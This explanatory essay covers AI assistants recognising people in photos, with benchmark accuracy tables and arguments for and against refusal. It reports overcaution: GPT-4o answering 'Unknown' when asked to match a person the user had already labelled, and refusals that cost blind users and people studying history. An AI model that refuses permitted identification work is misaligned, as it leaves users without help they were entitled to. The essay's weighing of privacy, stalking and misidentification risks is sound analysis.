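A model that rarely refuses may still be bad at recognising people. In *MultiPriv*, InternVL3.5-38B refused less than 1% of requests in every category. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, on four pictures of each of several celebrities, asking it to name the person.

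| Person pictured | Right | Wrong name | "Unable to identify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lionel Messi | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| J-Hope, of the band BTS | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Jimin, of the band BTS | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Of these 24 answers, 9 were right, 13 gave the wrong name and 2 gave no name. The model twice misidentified Messi as Ronaldo. The prompt called for only a sentence naming the person, which may have encouraged guessing. Even so, a user who did not know the people could not have told the right names from the wrong ones.

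Newer models recognise many famous pictures. In *Mandela-Bench* (2026), a study of how models handle forged versions of well-known images, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 391 of 594 images in the people category (66%), and GPT-5.6 recognised 116 of 185 (63%). *Mandela-Bench* argues that models remember such images instead of looking closely at them. These percentages therefore don't measure how well the models would recognise the same people in new photos, let alone people who are not famous.

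Assistants can also refuse to recognise people whom the user has already identified. *MMPB* (2025) gave GPT-4o a labelled picture of a person and asked whether the same person appeared in another picture. GPT-4o sometimes answered "Unknown". When asked why, it cited deliberate safety training and laws on biometric data. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but OpenAI's 2023 system card listed comparing two pictures of a person among the requests that GPT-4 should refuse.

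### Whether assistants should refuse

One reason for an assistant to refuse is that Illinois and the EU require consent for many uses of biometric data, and the assistant cannot ask the person in an uploaded picture. Meta won against Zellmer by arguing that a face signature identifies nobody without a template to compare it with. That argument would be harder to make for a model that needs no template.

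Another reason is that the assistant may give the wrong name. Agarwal warned that the model might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or confuse one technology executive with another. Unlike PimEyes, an assistant may give only a name, with no matching pictures or source pages for the user to check. If the picture shows a suspected thief or a protester, the mistake could seriously harm the person named.

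An exception for public figures would reduce the inconvenience of refusals, but would be hard to apply. The model might mistake a private person for a celebrity who looks similar. The developer would also have to decide how famous someone must be. OpenAI raised the question in 2023 with the example of the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing died in 1954, so naming him in a photo can't help anyone follow or harass him, and a refusal mainly inconveniences people who want to learn about history.

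The strongest objection to refusing to name people in photos comes from blind users, who lose more than sighted people do. They also lost more in 2021, when Facebook's photo descriptions stopped naming people. OpenAI asked in its system card whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration, but did not answer. An exception only for them would require the company to check who was blind, and would still involve analysing the faces of people who had not agreed to it.

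People can also pay for a face search elsewhere when an assistant refuses to identify someone. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* noted in 2023 that GPT-4 was far less capable of identifying people than services such as PimEyes. A determined stalker therefore loses little when ChatGPT refuses. But many people who would never pay for a face search already have an assistant on their phone, and could easily ask it who someone is if it were willing to answer.

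A narrower option would be to let users supply labelled pictures of their friends and have the assistant look only for those people. This would help a blind user find a friend in a group photo, and it would not name strangers. It would work much like Facebook's friends-only matching, but Facebook required both people to accept the connection, and an assistant has no such check. A man could upload a picture of a former partner, label it with her name and ask the assistant to look for her in photos of a crowd.
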